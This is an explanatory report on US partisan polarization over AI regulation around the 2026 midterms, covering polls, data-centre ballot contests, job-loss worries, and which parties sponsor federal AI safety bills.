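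Voters may split over competition with China sooner than over whether AI is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind China, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead.

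Neither party has a secure advantage on the issue. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats. If voters already saw AI safety as one party's cause, the two polls would probably favor the same party.

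#### After the midterms

The midterms left it unclear how much AI influenced votes. AI drove only 1% of votes in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results could be right if Cygnal's respondents had to name their main reason and NBC's could call several issues important.

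Voters had a more direct say on data centres than on any other AI issue, and they did not divide by party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told a Newsweek event that there was not "much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans" in the areas that voted for restrictions. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites September polling that put Republican opposition to data centres at 47%, although Trump has called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax.

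A party split over AI may start with jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's effects on prices, product quality and work. People who expected AI to replace workers wanted rules to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs already lined up with political preferences, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit the division. The survey was about economic effects, so it doesn't show a similar split over catastrophic risk, but a party fight over jobs could spread to safety bills.

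Party affiliation itself does not seem to affect how often people use AI. *The Politics of AI*, which analyses data from Gallup's workforce panel, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats are more likely to have jobs in which people use AI.

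How far Trump can change Republican opinion depends partly on whether voters follow their leaders. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that in the last great sorting of American parties, leaders made their differences clear and voters then chose the party that matched what they already believed, rather than adopting their leaders' views. If the same is true of AI, Trump's attacks could lose him some Republicans who want safety rules. If voters mostly take their opinions from leaders, those Republicans will adopt his view.

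Signs of partisan sorting are clearer in Congress, where the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act have no Republican sponsors. Both bills leave stronger state laws in place, so Republicans may be declining to sponsor them because they want federal law to override state laws, rather than because they oppose safety rules. Some cross-party cooperation continues, including Republican Celeste Maloy's work on the SAFE AI Act.

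From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, and the best-known AI bills will probably have Democratic lead sponsors. Republicans who saw AI safety as a neutral subject in 2025 may then see it as a Democratic programme. Whether Maloy, Nathaniel Moran and Jay Obernolte sponsor AI safety bills again in the new Congress will be useful early evidence of whether this is happening.

Some laws could survive even if the parties split on AI safety. Yandle thought that rules that came from a hard-won political bargain were hard to undo, because the people who benefit will fight to keep them. California, New York and Illinois also have Democratic majorities that could keep their frontier AI laws without Republican help. Chip controls would be more vulnerable, since they depend on the president to enforce them.
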